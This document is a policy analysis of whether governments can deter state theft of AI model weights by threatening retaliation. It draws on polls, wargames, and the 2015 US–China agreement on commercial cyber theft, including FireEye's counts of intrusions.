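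The loss from the first theft shouldn't affect whether a government retaliates, because it bears that loss either way. Suppose sanctions would cost the government $4 billion, including the effects of the thief's response. A second theft next year would cost it $20 billion, and retaliating now would lower the chance of that theft from 30% to 15%. The expected benefit of retaliating is 15% of $20 billion, or $3 billion. That is less than the sanctions would cost, so on these figures the government should hold back, whether the first theft cost it $1 billion or $100 billion. If it expects to have three such models worth stealing in the future rather than one, with the same figures for each, the benefit rises to $9 billion and it should retaliate.

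### Reasons to retaliate anyway

A government that expects many attempts over many years has a good reason to punish an early one, because doing so can deter both the culprit and other potential thieves who are watching. This reason disappears if both sides think the stolen model will decide the AI race, since no later theft would matter much.

Retaliation can also slow the thief's use of the model. The victim could stop selling the thief chips, prevent its companies from renting foreign data centres, or disrupt the servers that run the stolen copy. These measures help the victim even if they discourage no one else, so a thief has more reason to believe a threat to use them than a threat to impose a penalty that only hurts both sides. But a government that would gain from cutting off a rival's chips may do so even if the rival steals nothing, in which case the threat gives the rival no reason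 to hold back from theft.

Leaders may also retaliate because voters and politicians demand it. In a June 2026 survey, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought it important for the United States to be the AI leader. President Trump has said that the country must have the world's most powerful AI systems, so he would find it awkward to ignore the theft of one. Some advocates already want a tougher response. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood, 2026) urges the government to "go on offense" to deter Chinese theft and sabotage. It is less clear whether ordinary voters would agree, because researchers have mostly asked them about other kinds of cyber operation.

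### What the public would support

Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider ran the best-known experiment and described it in an article for Good Authority. They recruited almost 1,100 Americans through an online labour market and had each read about an attack on critical American infrastructure. They varied the means of attack (hacking, airstrikes or nuclear weapons) and its severity, then asked what retaliation people would support. When the attack killed thousands of Americans, 42% supported airstrikes in response to hacking, 55% in response to conventional weapons and 62% in response to a nuclear weapon.

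*Responding to Uncertainty*, a later paper on covert attacks, summarises Kreps and Schneider's 2019 journal study as finding that people were less supportive of retaliation against cyber operations than against physical ones with the same effects. People may have found it hard to imagine a cyberattack that kills, or may have thought the attacker would be harder to identify. Either way, the theft of model weights gives people less reason to support retaliation than a deadly cyberattack would, since it destroys nothing and kills nobody immediately.

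A poll about a real theft is more relevant. In December 2020, the public learned that Russian intelligence had used SolarWinds software to steal information from American government departments and large companies. President-elect Joe Biden promised substantial penalties for those responsible, and Senator Mitt Romney called the hack an invasion. *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack*, in The National Interest, reports a poll of 2,500 Americans taken within days. Asked which response they most preferred, 42% chose retaliation by hacking or physical force, 42% chose sanctions, 9% chose a public denunciation and 6% wanted no response.

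Most respondents rejected an offensive response, which the article presents as reluctance to retaliate. But 84% wanted sanctions or something harsher, and sanctions are the most likely punishment for weight theft. Only 15% would have been content with a verbal response or none. The public would therefore probably support a president who sanctioned a thief, but probably not one who ordered a military strike.

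In the same poll, more than two-thirds of respondents wanted offensive retaliation for a hypothetical physical break-in, sponsored by Russia, that resulted in the theft of large amounts of personal data. The comparison is loose, because that question called the break-in an "attack" and described different losses, but it suggests that a thief has less to fear from public anger if it hacks in than if it sends burglars.

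Economic damage can also make people angry. Inkstick's *Ladder Theory Part II* describes an experiment by Leal and Musgrave in which people chose about the same retaliation for a cyberattack that did billions of dollars of damage as for one that killed several people. Whether the target was a business, a hospital or the military mattered less. A government could plausibly win support for punishing the theft of a company's most valuable model if it could credibly estimate the loss.

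### What players do in wargames

In wargames, people play leaders who have to choose a response. The Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* (2019), by Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano, cites two earlier studies. In one, Schneider reviewed American crisis games held between 2011 and 2016 and found that officials were reluctant to escalate. They used offensive cyber operations only after conventional strikes had begun, and worried that these operations would raise the risk of nuclear war. In the other, a 2016 study from the University of California, Berkeley, participants hesitated to use their most powerful cyber capabilities even during military disputes.

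Jensen and Valeriano then ran a crisis simulation as a survey, with 2,993 usable responses from the United States, Russia and Israel. Respondents advised an invented country, Green, in a dispute with its nuclear-armed rival, Purple. The researchers randomly varied whether a cyber incident had set off the crisis and whether Green could respond with cyber operations.

| Country | Reduce tensions | Respond in proportion | Escalate |
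|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 39.0% | 51.2% | 9.9% |
| Russia | 51.0% | 33.2% | 15.8% |
| Israel | 47.1% | 47.4% | 5.5% |

Escalation was the least popular choice in all three countries. But about half the Americans wanted a proportionate response, which could mean a private warning, sanctions on individuals or a show of military force. An experiment with 800 people reported by The Monkey Cage (2018) had a similar result. In it, 52% chose to reduce tensions, 30% chose a minor diplomatic or economic escalation and 18% chose offensive escalation. Based on these results, a thief should expect some retaliation, but not retaliation severe enough to outweigh the value of a leading model.

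*Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) describes Tantalus, a newer wargame that also examined the attacker's side. In 394 games, 1,090 players each chose an action, saw any relevant threats from the others, and could then change their plan before it took effect. This let the researchers count the attacks that threats prevented, which is almost impossible in real life. Threats deterred planned cyber operations about as well as planned conventional attacks. Yet players threatened each other far less often when they feared a cyber operation, as if they thought such operations were inevitable.

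Booth and Reddie conclude that governments are neglecting a tool that works. Their result suggests that attackers don't dismiss a threat just because it concerns hacking, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to threaten AI thieves. It is weaker evidence about the theft of weights, because they report results for cyber operations in general, and a spy can expect to go unnoticed for much longer than someone who attacks a power grid. The evidence also comes from a game, where players who wrongly assume a threat is empty lose only the game.

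The restraint that players show may not last in a real crisis either. Healey and Jervis (2020) argue that cyber conflict can ease tensions between states or escalate them, and that which is more likely depends on how close the states are to war. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* warns that nobody has enough direct experience to assume that cyber operations calm a crisis.

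Nobody appears to have published a survey or wargame on retaliation for stolen model weights. Existing exercises on advanced AI concern other emergencies. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), for example, reports on four sessions in which a simulated National Security Council dealt with a "robot insurgency". An exercise on theft would be easy to design. Players could learn of a possible theft two months late, with incomplete evidence, and weigh sanctions against a threatened cut in rare-earth exports. Varying the type of model stolen would test whether players become more willing to retaliate as the stakes rise.

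### Do higher stakes make the threat more believable?

A government would probably try harder to punish the theft of a more valuable model. It would assign better investigators, the public would care more, and preventing the next theft would be worth a larger sacrifice.

Higher stakes make some retaliation more likely, but they also raise the thief's expected gain, and with it the penalty needed to outweigh that gain. Imposing a heavier penalty hurts the victim more and invites a stronger response, so the thief has more reason to doubt that the victim would go through with it. The stolen model may also strengthen the thief's ability to hit back. The thief may therefore expect some retaliation without believing it would be severe enough to outweigh the gain.

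This example compares thefts of three different models. Each campaign costs $50 million and has a 20% chance of success, and the victim has a 40% chance of detecting it and identifying the culprit. The values, the thief's estimates of the victim's resolve, and the assumption that the victim also punishes failed attempts are illustrative guesses.

| Stolen model | Value to the thief | Thief's estimate of the chance that an identified culprit suffers retaliation | Loss needed to deter |
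|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial chatbot | $1 billion | 80% | about $470 million |
| Model with strong hacking ability | $20 billion | 50% | about $20 billion |
| Model that can automate AI research | $1 trillion | 70% | about $710 billion |

**The commercial chatbot.** Stealing a model that anyone can already use for a monthly fee mainly harms the company that made it. Proportionate penalties would include criminal charges, import bans on products built with the weights, and sanctions on the companies that sell them. The United States has used similar measures for years with little harm to itself, so a thief would have good reason to expect them. Just Security has published a proposal to respond to Chinese distillation with such measures, applying existing legal powers in phases. These penalties could cost a large company $470 million if it wants to sell the product abroad. An intelligence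 service has no such sales to lose, but it could use an open-weight model instead of stealing one.

The case of a stolen model with strong hacking ability is harder, because the harm depends on what the thief does next. If the thief uses the model to find flaws in foreign software and spy through them, it is doing what the victim's own agencies do. If it uses the model to shut down hospitals, the victim can treat that as an attack, and a threat of serious retaliation becomes much easier to believe. A government might therefore do better to threaten moderate retaliation for stealing the model and severe retaliation for using it destructively.

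Only the first threat protects the weights. A proportionate response to a theft that has not yet hurt anyone would probably inflict much less than the required $20 billion loss. The victim could expose the intelligence service's tools, disrupt its servers and sanction its suppliers. Broad trade sanctions could inflict the full loss, but they would look excessive while the damage was still hypothetical.

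The thief could also use the stolen model to respond to retaliation. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that publicly known cyber operations have mostly had tactical effects and examines how AI could change the conditions that kept them limited. If AI makes larger attacks feasible, a government with many poorly protected water plants and hospitals will be more reluctant to retaliate. But the government still has its own copy of the model and can use it to find and fix many of the flaws the thief could exploit. Over the months that an investigation takes, these fixes would reduce both the thief's advantage and the government's fear of retaliating.

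**The model that can automate AI research.** Here the victim has the strongest reason to act, because the stolen model could help its rival build better ones. It would want to slow this down, so an embargo on chips and the equipment for making them would be both useful to the victim and easy to believe. A government might also consider physical attacks on the data centres that run the model. These would risk war between nuclear powers over a copied file, and a thief could reasonably doubt that any leader would order them. (Sabotaging a rival's AI project to stop it from overtaking you, whether or not it has stolen anything, is a different threat.)

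But even a thief who believed in the embargo might steal the model. Writing about American promises of restraint, Patell and Guest point out that sums that seem large today could seem trivial to a country that expects powerful AI to bring massive economic growth. The same is true of penalties. A thief who expects the model to make it much richer and stronger will give less weight to sanctions, and may hope to be too powerful to punish by the time the investigators finish. With the values in the table, retaliation would have to cost the thief about $500 billion to deter the theft, even if it were certain to follow once the culprit was identified.

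Higher stakes thus make the victim more willing to act, but they don't make theft less attractive to a thief who weighs the model's value against the chance of retaliation. In this example, the value rises a thousandfold between the first row and the last, while the chance of retaliation can't rise above 100%. The threat may be least believable for the hacking model, because its theft is serious enough to call for heavy penalties but too much like ordinary espionage to justify them.

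### When the weights belong to a company

The government would be threatening to retaliate over a private company's property. Stealing plans for a fighter jet plainly harms the armed forces, but if a state steals a company's model, voters may ask why farmers should lose their export markets over a rich company's poor security. *AI Security Priorities* notes that the American government has made no clear commitment to protect privately owned frontier models, and that adversaries may reasonably conclude that theft is an acceptable risk.

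Potential thieves may not distinguish so sharply between the company and the state. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. Someone who thinks this way will expect the American government to take the theft of a Google model seriously, which makes the threat of retaliation credible. But they may also consider the company a legitimate target for espionage, which can make the theft more attractive.

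Lonergan (2025) observes in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* that companies' interests may also differ from the government's. The company will often be the first to notice a theft but may prefer to keep quiet, and a government can't retaliate for a theft nobody reports. Requiring companies to report suspected thefts promptly, even if only confidentially, would help more than another public warning.

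A firm promise of retaliation could also weaken security if it led a company to rely on the government to deal with thieves. The government could promise to retaliate only when the company had good security, but it would struggle to keep to that condition. A thief could target the company with the worst security, and the government would then have to either leave a serious theft unpunished or retaliate and reward the company's carelessness.

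### Making the threat harder to abandon

A government can try to commit itself in advance to retaliating by making it damaging or difficult to back down. Theorists call this tying hands. Each of the main methods helps in some situations and creates problems in others.

A law could automatically impose specific sanctions once investigators formally blame a state for stealing weights. Leaders would then have less opportunity to back down, and the thief could work out the penalty beforehand. The danger is a false accusation. If the law applies whenever investigators are at least 80% sure, and their confidence is well founded, the sanctions will punish an innocent state in one in five of the cases that only just meet the threshold, and that state may well retaliate. Raising the threshold to 95% reduces the error to one in twenty but lets more thieves escape punishment.

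An automatic penalty also prevents a government from bargaining, for instance by offering to suspend sanctions if the thief agrees not to share the weights. Most governments would want an exemption for emergencies, and thieves would expect them to use it. Officials who disliked the penalty could avoid it by never formally naming the culprit. Automatic penalties are therefore most suitable when they are small and reversible, such as freezing the foreign assets of companies that sell a stolen model.

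A leader who publicly threatens to retaliate for the theft of frontier weights stands to lose face by doing nothing if a theft occurs, a loss political scientists call an audience cost. A public red line also gives thieves a threat to consider, and players in Tantalus too often failed to make one. Lonergan notes that great powers have had more success deterring specific cyberattacks in certain contexts than deterring malicious hacking generally, which is a reason to draw the line narrowly.

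Audience costs work poorly for secret thefts because the public can't punish a leader for ignoring a theft it never hears about. A government that found a stolen copy on a foreign network might stay silent and tell itself that it was protecting its sources. The thief knows this, so a red line is most convincing for acts that would become public anyway. If the theft does become public, the leader may have to carry out an unwise threat to save face. Rivals can also infer from a precise red line what they can do without crossing it. For example, a warning about model weights alone would seem to permit the theft of training code.

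*AI Security Priorities* adds that declaring AI systems to be strategic assets could advertise both their value and their vulnerability. For frontier models in general, this risk seems small, because the companies already publicise the importance of their work. The risk is larger if the government names a particular unreleased model or raises the promised penalty just after one company makes a breakthrough, because the announcement would point foreign agencies to a target they might not have known about.

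A government can be deliberately ambiguous, saying that it will respond but not how, so that it can adjust the penalty to the evidence, the damage and its relations with the thief. According to Kreps and Schneider, the Pentagon's 2015 cyber strategy kept all options for retaliation open, but the United States responded to cyberattacks mostly with diplomatic, legal and economic measures. A thief who looks at that record may take vague language to mean that the penalty will be mild.

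An extreme threat does not solve this problem. Kreps and Schneider wrote amid rumours that the Trump administration would threaten nuclear retaliation for a major cyberattack on infrastructure. They concluded that Americans would find such retaliation excessive, so adversaries would not believe the threat. For weight theft, a government would do better to state clearly that it will retaliate without specifying how, provided it has punished earlier cases. Without that record, vagueness gives the thief more reason to hope to go unpunished.

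Allies could promise to retaliate together. RUSI's *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World* examines how Britain and its allies could deter a repeat of a severe cyberattack, and recommends combining preventive and retaliatory measures across different areas of policy. For AI theft, allies would add most to an embargo on chips, because the supply chain spans several countries. They could also check each other's evidence, which would lower the risk of blaming the wrong state.

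However, a coalition may be slower and less certain to act. If three governments each have an independent 80% chance of agreeing to sanctions and all must agree, the chance of joint action is only 51%. The thief can reduce that chance further by threatening the ally that depends most on its trade. Sharing the evidence exposes intelligence sources to more people, and some allies may want the same weights. It would be better for each ally to commit to penalties it can impose without unanimous approval, and for the largest economy to act even if others hesitate.

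All these methods also depend on who holds office. Patell and Guest warn that a signal from today's leaders may lose its value because they can be replaced or change their minds. A law or treaty is more likely than a speech to survive an election, but a new government can still decline to enforce it. Punishing a minor theft may be more convincing than any declaration, since it shows that the government is willing to accept the consequences of retaliating. It also uses up some of the penalties that the government could threaten next time.

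### Why a threat needs a promise of restraint

A threat works only if the other side would be better off not stealing the model. As Lonergan explains in summarising Schelling's theory, a state must believe that it won't be punished anyway if it complies. Suppose a state expects to lose $10 billion from sanctions if it steals a model and $9 billion if it doesn't. However credible the sanctions are, they deter theft only as much as a $1 billion penalty would.

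China may already doubt that it would gain anything by refraining from theft, since the United States limits its access to advanced chips and has threatened Chinese AI companies with sanctions over distillation. To keep the threat useful, the United States would have to reserve some serious measures for theft alone. This would be hard during a technological race, because the measures that would hurt a thief most would also help the United States keep its lead.

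Faster and more automatic punishment makes the promise to spare states that don't steal even less believable. Lonergan raises this problem about military AI, where a machine might start a response too quickly for anyone to stop it. An automatic sanctions law would be slower, but if it made mistakes and offered no appeal, an innocent state would have less reason not to steal. The law could include a short period for the accused government to answer the evidence in private, although a guilty government would use that time to hide evidence.

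Domestic politics may make promises of restraint harder to believe than threats. Voters may punish a leader who fails to retaliate for a theft, but Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit. A written agreement that benefited both sides would be more credible than an assurance alone, because a side that broke it would lose those benefits.

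The victim's own espionage complicates the promise further. If American agencies steal weights from Chinese laboratories while Washington threatens China for doing the same, Chinese leaders have little reason to expect mutual restraint. They may also see theft as a way to keep up with a rival that steals. The Chinese commerce ministry has already accused many American AI companies of distilling Chinese models. This accusation doesn't prove that they did, but it shows how easily each side can portray itself as the victim.

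Giving up all espionage against AI laboratories would also weaken the threat, because the United States would need spies in foreign laboratories to discover that one was secretly running a stolen model. It could promise to look without copying weights, but a foreign security team that found an intruder on its servers could not be sure what the intruder had come for. Jensen and Valeriano note that states are likely to mistake intelligence gathering for preparations for an attack, and they could just as easily mistake it for theft. Even if the United States kept its promise, a foreign laboratory would find it as hard as an American one to confirm that nobody had copied its weights.

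## The 2015 United States–China agreement: did a threat of sanctions reduce theft?

In 2015 the United States threatened China with sanctions for stealing trade secrets through computer networks, and within a month China publicly promised to stop. A security company counted Chinese break-ins before and after the promise, which makes this the best-documented test of whether threats of punishment reduce state theft.

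### From criminal charges to a promise

In May 2014 a grand jury in Pennsylvania charged five officers of the Chinese army's Unit 61398 with hacking five companies and a trade union. The Justice Department's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations* lists 31 counts and dates the thefts from 2006 to 2014. One officer allegedly took pipe designs from Westinghouse while it was building four nuclear power plants in China and negotiating with a Chinese state-owned company. Another allegedly took SolarWorld's cost data and its lawyers' messages about a trade dispute. These were the first charges the United States had brought against known state actors for hacking. Tandon (2014) reported in *US files first charges on hacking, infuriating China* that China summoned the American ambassador and suspended cooperation on cyber issues.

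In April 2015 President Obama signed an order that let the Treasury freeze the American assets of foreign hackers who stole trade secrets for commercial advantage, if the theft seriously threatened US security or the US economy. The White House's *Executive Order 13694* (2015) also covered attempted thefts and anyone who knowingly received or used the stolen secrets for profit. Including recipients mattered because a company that sells abroad has more to lose from American sanctions than an army hacker does.

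At the end of August, a few weeks before President Xi Jinping's first state visit to Washington, officials told reporters that the administration was preparing sanctions. They expected to target about five companies, which could lose access to American financial markets (Paletta and Davis, 2015, *White House Readying Sanctions Plan Against Chinese Firms for Cybertheft*). Xi sent a special envoy, Meng Jianzhu, who met American officials from September 9 to 12. On September 16 Obama told business leaders that the United States was preparing measures that would put significant strain on the relationship if the problem continued. The same day, *Obama administration will hold China sanctions after all* (Hackett, 2015) reported that the administration would probably not impose sanctions before the visit. On September 25 the two presidents announced their agreement.

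The Council on Foreign Relations concluded that the threat "seemed to have worked". The threat probably did help to get the promise, since China had long rejected the American distinction between commercial theft and ordinary spying. It is harder to establish whether the threat reduced theft.

### What China promised

According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2015), neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by cyber means "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The wording did not cover bribing an employee to carry out files, or hacking for military or intelligence purposes. A government could also deny knowing what its contractors were doing. The China Story, a yearbook on Chinese affairs, noted that the agreement did not define the difference between commercial and national security espionage,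 and that China's definition of national security includes several commercial sectors.

In the White House's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Xi said through an interpreter that neither government would engage in or knowingly support online theft of intellectual property. His version was broader in one respect, because it did not mention the purpose of the theft. But according to Obama, Xi also told him that he could not guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people.

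The two governments agreed to hold ministerial talks twice a year, set up a hotline and answer each other's requests for help with investigations. They did not agree on inspections or penalties for breaking the promise. Obama kept the sanctions available and said the question now was whether actions would follow words.

### What FireEye counted

The main evidence on what happened next is FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016). FireEye was an American company that investigated break-ins for its clients and monitored their networks. It reviewed activity from early 2013 to mid-2016 by 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests, and counted each time one of them got into a victim's network remotely. It found 262 compromises, 182 of them in the United States and the rest in 25 other countries.

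Active compromises fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. Activity dropped again just before Xi's visit, and FireEye suggested that China might have arranged this to avoid bad publicity.

FireEye's data may have missed many intrusions because the company saw mainly its own clients' networks, and it acknowledged that its view varied between regions. It could not count intrusions that nobody had noticed, or those by hackers who had hidden their links to China. It also counted the theft of a company's most valuable design the same as a break-in that took nothing, and did not separate commercial theft from the ordinary spying that the agreement allowed.

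The blog emptywheel pointed out that the counts for recent months might rise as companies discovered old intrusions. If victims find only a third of intrusions within six months, a constant rate of hacking will look like a two-thirds drop in the latest months. Late discovery could exaggerate the fall in early 2016, but it's a much weaker explanation for a decline that was already under way in 2014.

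The monthly figures count active compromises, not new ones. FireEye found only 262 compromises in more than three years, so for 70 to be active at once, many probably lasted for months. Part of the fall may therefore have happened because clients were removing intruders sooner, which would be a success for defence, not deterrence.

FireEye had no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate the decline in Chinese hacking. It later cut its 2016 revenue forecast from at least $780 million to at most $728 million, and IBTimes UK's *Decline in Chinese hacking causes cybersecurity firm FireEye to slash jobs* linked the company's troubles to the decline.

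### Why did the number of intrusions fall?

The competing explanations predict different things about when and where theft should have fallen.

| Explanation | When the fall should start | Where it should appear |
|---|---|---|
| Threat of sanctions | April 2015 at the earliest | Mainly in the United States |
| Charges against army officers | After May 2014 | Mainly in the United States |
| China's military reforms and anti-corruption drive | Gradually, from about 2013 | In every country |
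| Stealthier hacking | Whenever the hackers improved | In every country, but only in the count |

The sanctions threat came too late to have started the decline. It may have kept the decline going or caused the lull before the visit, but nobody knows how many intrusions there would have been without it.

The timing fits the criminal charges much better, since the fall began within weeks or months of them. However, at about the same time, Xi was changing the organisations that did the hacking. He had been cracking down since 2012 on officials who used state resources for their own purposes, and in February 2014 he took charge of a new central group on internet security. At the end of 2015 he brought the military's cyber operations together in a new Strategic Support Force. FireEye thought these reforms had reduced unauthorised hacking and made the remaining hacking more disciplined.

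The 2014 indictment describes the kind of side work that such reforms might have stopped. It alleges that Unit 61398 assigned one officer to do programming for a state-owned company, including work on a "secret" database of intelligence on the iron and steel industries. The charges may also have reinforced the reforms, because an embarrassing foreign indictment gave Xi another reason to bring such units under control.

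FireEye reported the decline for the United States and the other 25 countries combined. An equal fall in theft everywhere would suggest causes inside China or better concealment, but FireEye did not publish separate trends. It described one group that stopped breaking into American organisations after 2014 and then compromised others in Taiwan, India and Japan. Successful American deterrence could explain that shift, although it did not protect the new victims.

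The evidence for stealthier hacking is mixed. FireEye saw no coordinated change in methods. One group used the same tools against chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States from mid-2014 until June 2016, while another replaced many of its tools after a public report exposed one of them. But FireEye could describe only the groups it could still detect. Later American charges suggest that at least some of the work had moved to more professional hackers. The 2014 charges named army officers, whereas several in 2018 involved the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service.

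FireEye attributed the fall in break-ins to a combination of Xi's reforms, public exposure and American pressure. Its chief executive, Kevin Mandia, included the sanctions threat among the causes and said that "they all contributed", according to a Reuters story carried by NDTV. That may well be right, but the sanctions threat is more likely to have produced China's promise than the fall in break-ins.

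### Theft after the promise

Chinese groups kept breaking into companies after the agreement. FireEye saw 13 of them do so in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. In the spring of 2016, three groups got into four firms that made semiconductors or the chemicals used in them, though FireEye did not see them take any data. Another group spent months inside an American technology company and gathered files on navigation software, apparently to copy them out. Such software has both military and commercial uses, so even a proven theft might not have broken the agreement. In June 2016 a senior American official was still not ready to say that China was fully complying.

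By 2018 American officials were again alleging large-scale theft. Goldsmith and Williams (2018), in *The Failure of the United States' Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy*, cite a US Trade Representative investigation that found continuing intrusions in service of China's industrial policy. They also report that several of the crimes alleged in indictments from 2017 and 2018 took place after the 2015 agreement. They acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the apparent increase.

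If theft did increase, American policy may have contributed by weakening the threat of sanctions and reducing what China could gain by holding back. The Treasury had used its cyber sanctions against Iran, North Korea and Russia, but by the end of 2018 it had not used them against China for commercial theft. When officials proposed doing so that December, Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin reportedly blocked the plan for fear of derailing trade talks. The United States had imposed broad tariffs on China, which it justified partly by the theft of intellectual property, but President Trump also tied them to the trade deficit and other complaints. Chinese leaders therefore had little reason to think that stopping the theft would get the tariffs removed.

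### Did the indictments fail?

Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, and Williams, who ran a China centre at Yale, called the indictments "a magnificent failure". An indictment exposes a few hackers and stops them from travelling, but the thefts were worth billions of dollars to China. They also think indictments can weaken deterrence. A government that announces huge losses and then does little more than name the culprits shows other potential thieves that its defences are poor and that it is unable or unwilling to retaliate.

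Others had been more hopeful. Goldsmith and Williams quote James Lewis, an expert on cyber policy, who said in November 2015 that the indictments had had "an amazing effect in China". Maurer and Hinck (2019) replied to the criticism of the strategy a few months after it was published, and described a debate between two camps. Their later article, *Persistent Enforcement* (2020), counts 23 further sets of charges against people from China, Russia, North Korea, Iran and Syria, and analyses the strengths and weaknesses of charges as a policy response.

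There are good reasons not to judge the charges solely by whether theft stopped. Nye's comparison with crime suggests they may have worked even if some theft continued. Charges also occasionally lead to punishment. Su Bin, a Chinese businessman whom prosecutors accused in 2014 of helping to steal data on American military aircraft, pleaded guilty in 2016. The first indictment may also have made the 2015 sanctions threat more believable, because the United States had brought it despite the damage to relations. Goldsmith and Williams concede that the effect of indictments is hard to separate from that of trade measures and secret operations.

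Given these replies, "magnificent failure" seems too sweeping a description of the first indictment, which came just before a real fall in detected break-ins. The replies are less persuasive about later indictments. WJCT's *Charges Against Chinese Hackers Are Now Common. Why Don't They Deter Cyberattacks?* reports that the Justice Department charged at least a dozen people and companies in China-related hacking cases in 2018 alone, but officials said the theft had not stopped. The first indictment may have worried Chinese leaders in 2014 because it was unprecedented, but they had much less reason to worry once indictments had become routine and heavier penalties had not followed.

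### The theft that officials did not threaten to punish

In 2015 the American government also disclosed that hackers had broken into its personnel office and compromised the records of more than 21 million people, including background checks. American officials blamed China. But a CNN report carried by GantNews explained that the order on cyber sanctions did not address traditional government espionage. Officials treated the theft as something intelligence services do, and James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said he "kind of salutes them" for it.

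If theft of trade secrets fell after 2015 while ordinary espionage continued at the same rate, the difference would be evidence that the threat of sanctions deterred theft. FireEye observed continued spying on governments near China in late 2015 and 2016, but its monthly count doesn't separate theft of trade secrets from ordinary espionage. The personnel case therefore reveals more about American policy than about Chinese behaviour. Even an enormously damaging theft can bring no public punishment if officials regard its purpose as legitimate.

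### Salt Typhoon and the trade truce

Salt Typhoon is the American name for a Chinese hacking group that broke into major telephone companies, including Verizon, AT&T and T-Mobile. In December 2024, more than six months into the investigation, officials still did not know the extent of the breach, according to Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024). The group had obtained records of who Americans were communicating with, and it reportedly reached the phones of Donald Trump and JD Vance.

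The Treasury imposed limited sanctions in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. NDTV's *US Halted Plans To Sanction Chinese Spy Agency To Maintain Trade Truce* (2025) recounts a Financial Times report from that December that the Trump administration had halted plans to sanction the Ministry of State Security itself and its contractors, in order to protect a trade truce. Under the truce, reached on October 30, the United States refrained from imposing 100% tariffs and China held off on requiring export licences for important rare earths. Reuters could not immediately verify the report. An American official told Axios that the administration wanted good trade relations "without compromising on our national and economic security".

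Matt Pearl of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Axios that earlier administrations had also toned down action against China during economic negotiations. But Obama got a promise about hacking from China when he held back sanctions in 2015, whereas officials reportedly held them back in 2018 and 2025 for the sake of trade, with no known concession on hacking.

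The intrusions began well before the administration halted the sanctions, so that decision could have affected only what the hackers did afterwards. There is little public evidence about this. In 2025 an FBI official called the intruders "largely contained", but in February 2026 another said that the threat was "still very much ongoing" (CyberScoop's *FBI* (2026)). Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said in December 2025 that intelligence agencies had given him conflicting assessments and that he believed the hackers were still inside. These statements do not establish that the hackers became bolder after the decision, or that sanctions would have made them leave.

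Poor security also helped the hackers. War on the Rocks reports that, at a Senate hearing in December 2025, the breach was blamed on old equipment, weak passwords and updates that companies had failed to install for years. Fixing these weaknesses would have helped regardless of how China responded to sanctions.

The halted plan is better evidence about how the United States weighs its own interests. A thief who looks at 2018 and 2025 can reasonably conclude that the United States is unlikely to impose heavy sanctions while it needs a trade deal, and it has often needed one. In August 2026 China answered American measures against its companies with sanctions and limits on drone exports (McCarthy, 2026, *China hits US with sanctions, drone export curbs ahead of Xi visit*). The next month the two countries extended their truce by only two months beyond November (*Five key takeaways from Trump's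 summit with Xi Jinping in Washington*, 2026). Despite the truce, the United States sanctioned five Chinese companies linked to a former Google engineer in October, but that is a much smaller step than sanctioning China's main spy agency.

In a 2025 lecture summarised in CISAC's *Event Recap* (2025), Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, proposed studying whether the United States should make a different threat, to steal commercial secrets in return. This would match the punishment to the offence, but it would abandon the rule that the United States persuaded China to accept in 2015. The threat would also be weak in AI as long as American companies have the better models.

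### What carries over to model weights

Partial success was acceptable to the United States in 2015 because its companies had been losing secrets for years, and each theft avoided was a gain even if others continued. The same reduction in break-ins might achieve much less for model weights.

In the earlier example, a state that made 20 attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, had a 64% chance of getting the weights. A threat that cut the attempts by 90%, roughly the fall that FireEye found, would leave two attempts and reduce the chance to about 10%. But if the state responded by using only its best hackers, and each of the two attempts had a 30% chance of success, the same 90% fall in attempts would reduce the overall chance only to 51%.

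A government would also find it harder to tell whether a threat of sanctions was reducing the theft of model weights. FireEye could report a decline because it had hundreds of intrusions to count. No state theft of frontier weights has been publicly confirmed yet, so a drop in thefts wouldn't show up in the public record.

The 2015 threat targeted companies that wanted to raise money and sell goods in the United States. A similar threat could discourage a Chinese AI company in the same position from using stolen weights, but it could not discourage an intelligence service with nothing to sell. A promise worded like the 2015 one would cover neither that service nor an employee who carried the weights out on a drive.

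Even so, a temporary lull in theft could be more useful for model weights than it was for trade secrets, because models become outdated quickly. The United States would have to get a promise not to steal the weights before any were taken, whereas in 2015 it acted after at least eight years of thefts. Xi's visit helped because it gave both governments a deadline and a reason to avoid a public quarrel. A future summit could do the same, but the United States would have to decide beforehand that protecting the models was worth risking a trade deal.

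## What governments have threatened over the copying of AI models

By December 2026 the United States had said repeatedly that it wanted to protect its AI models, but it had not said publicly what it would do to a state that stole a model's weights. It had threatened Chinese companies with sanctions over distillation. That dispute is the closest case so far to a real test of whether threats deter AI theft, though it is not a close match.

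### What the United States has said about weights

President Biden's October 2024 National Security Memorandum on AI made it official policy to protect American AI from foreign intelligence services and called this a "top-tier intelligence priority". President Trump's July 2025 AI Action Plan aimed to preserve the American lead and warned against adversaries free-riding on American innovation. *AI Security Priorities* summarises both documents and concludes that the United States has not said how it would respond to a theft.

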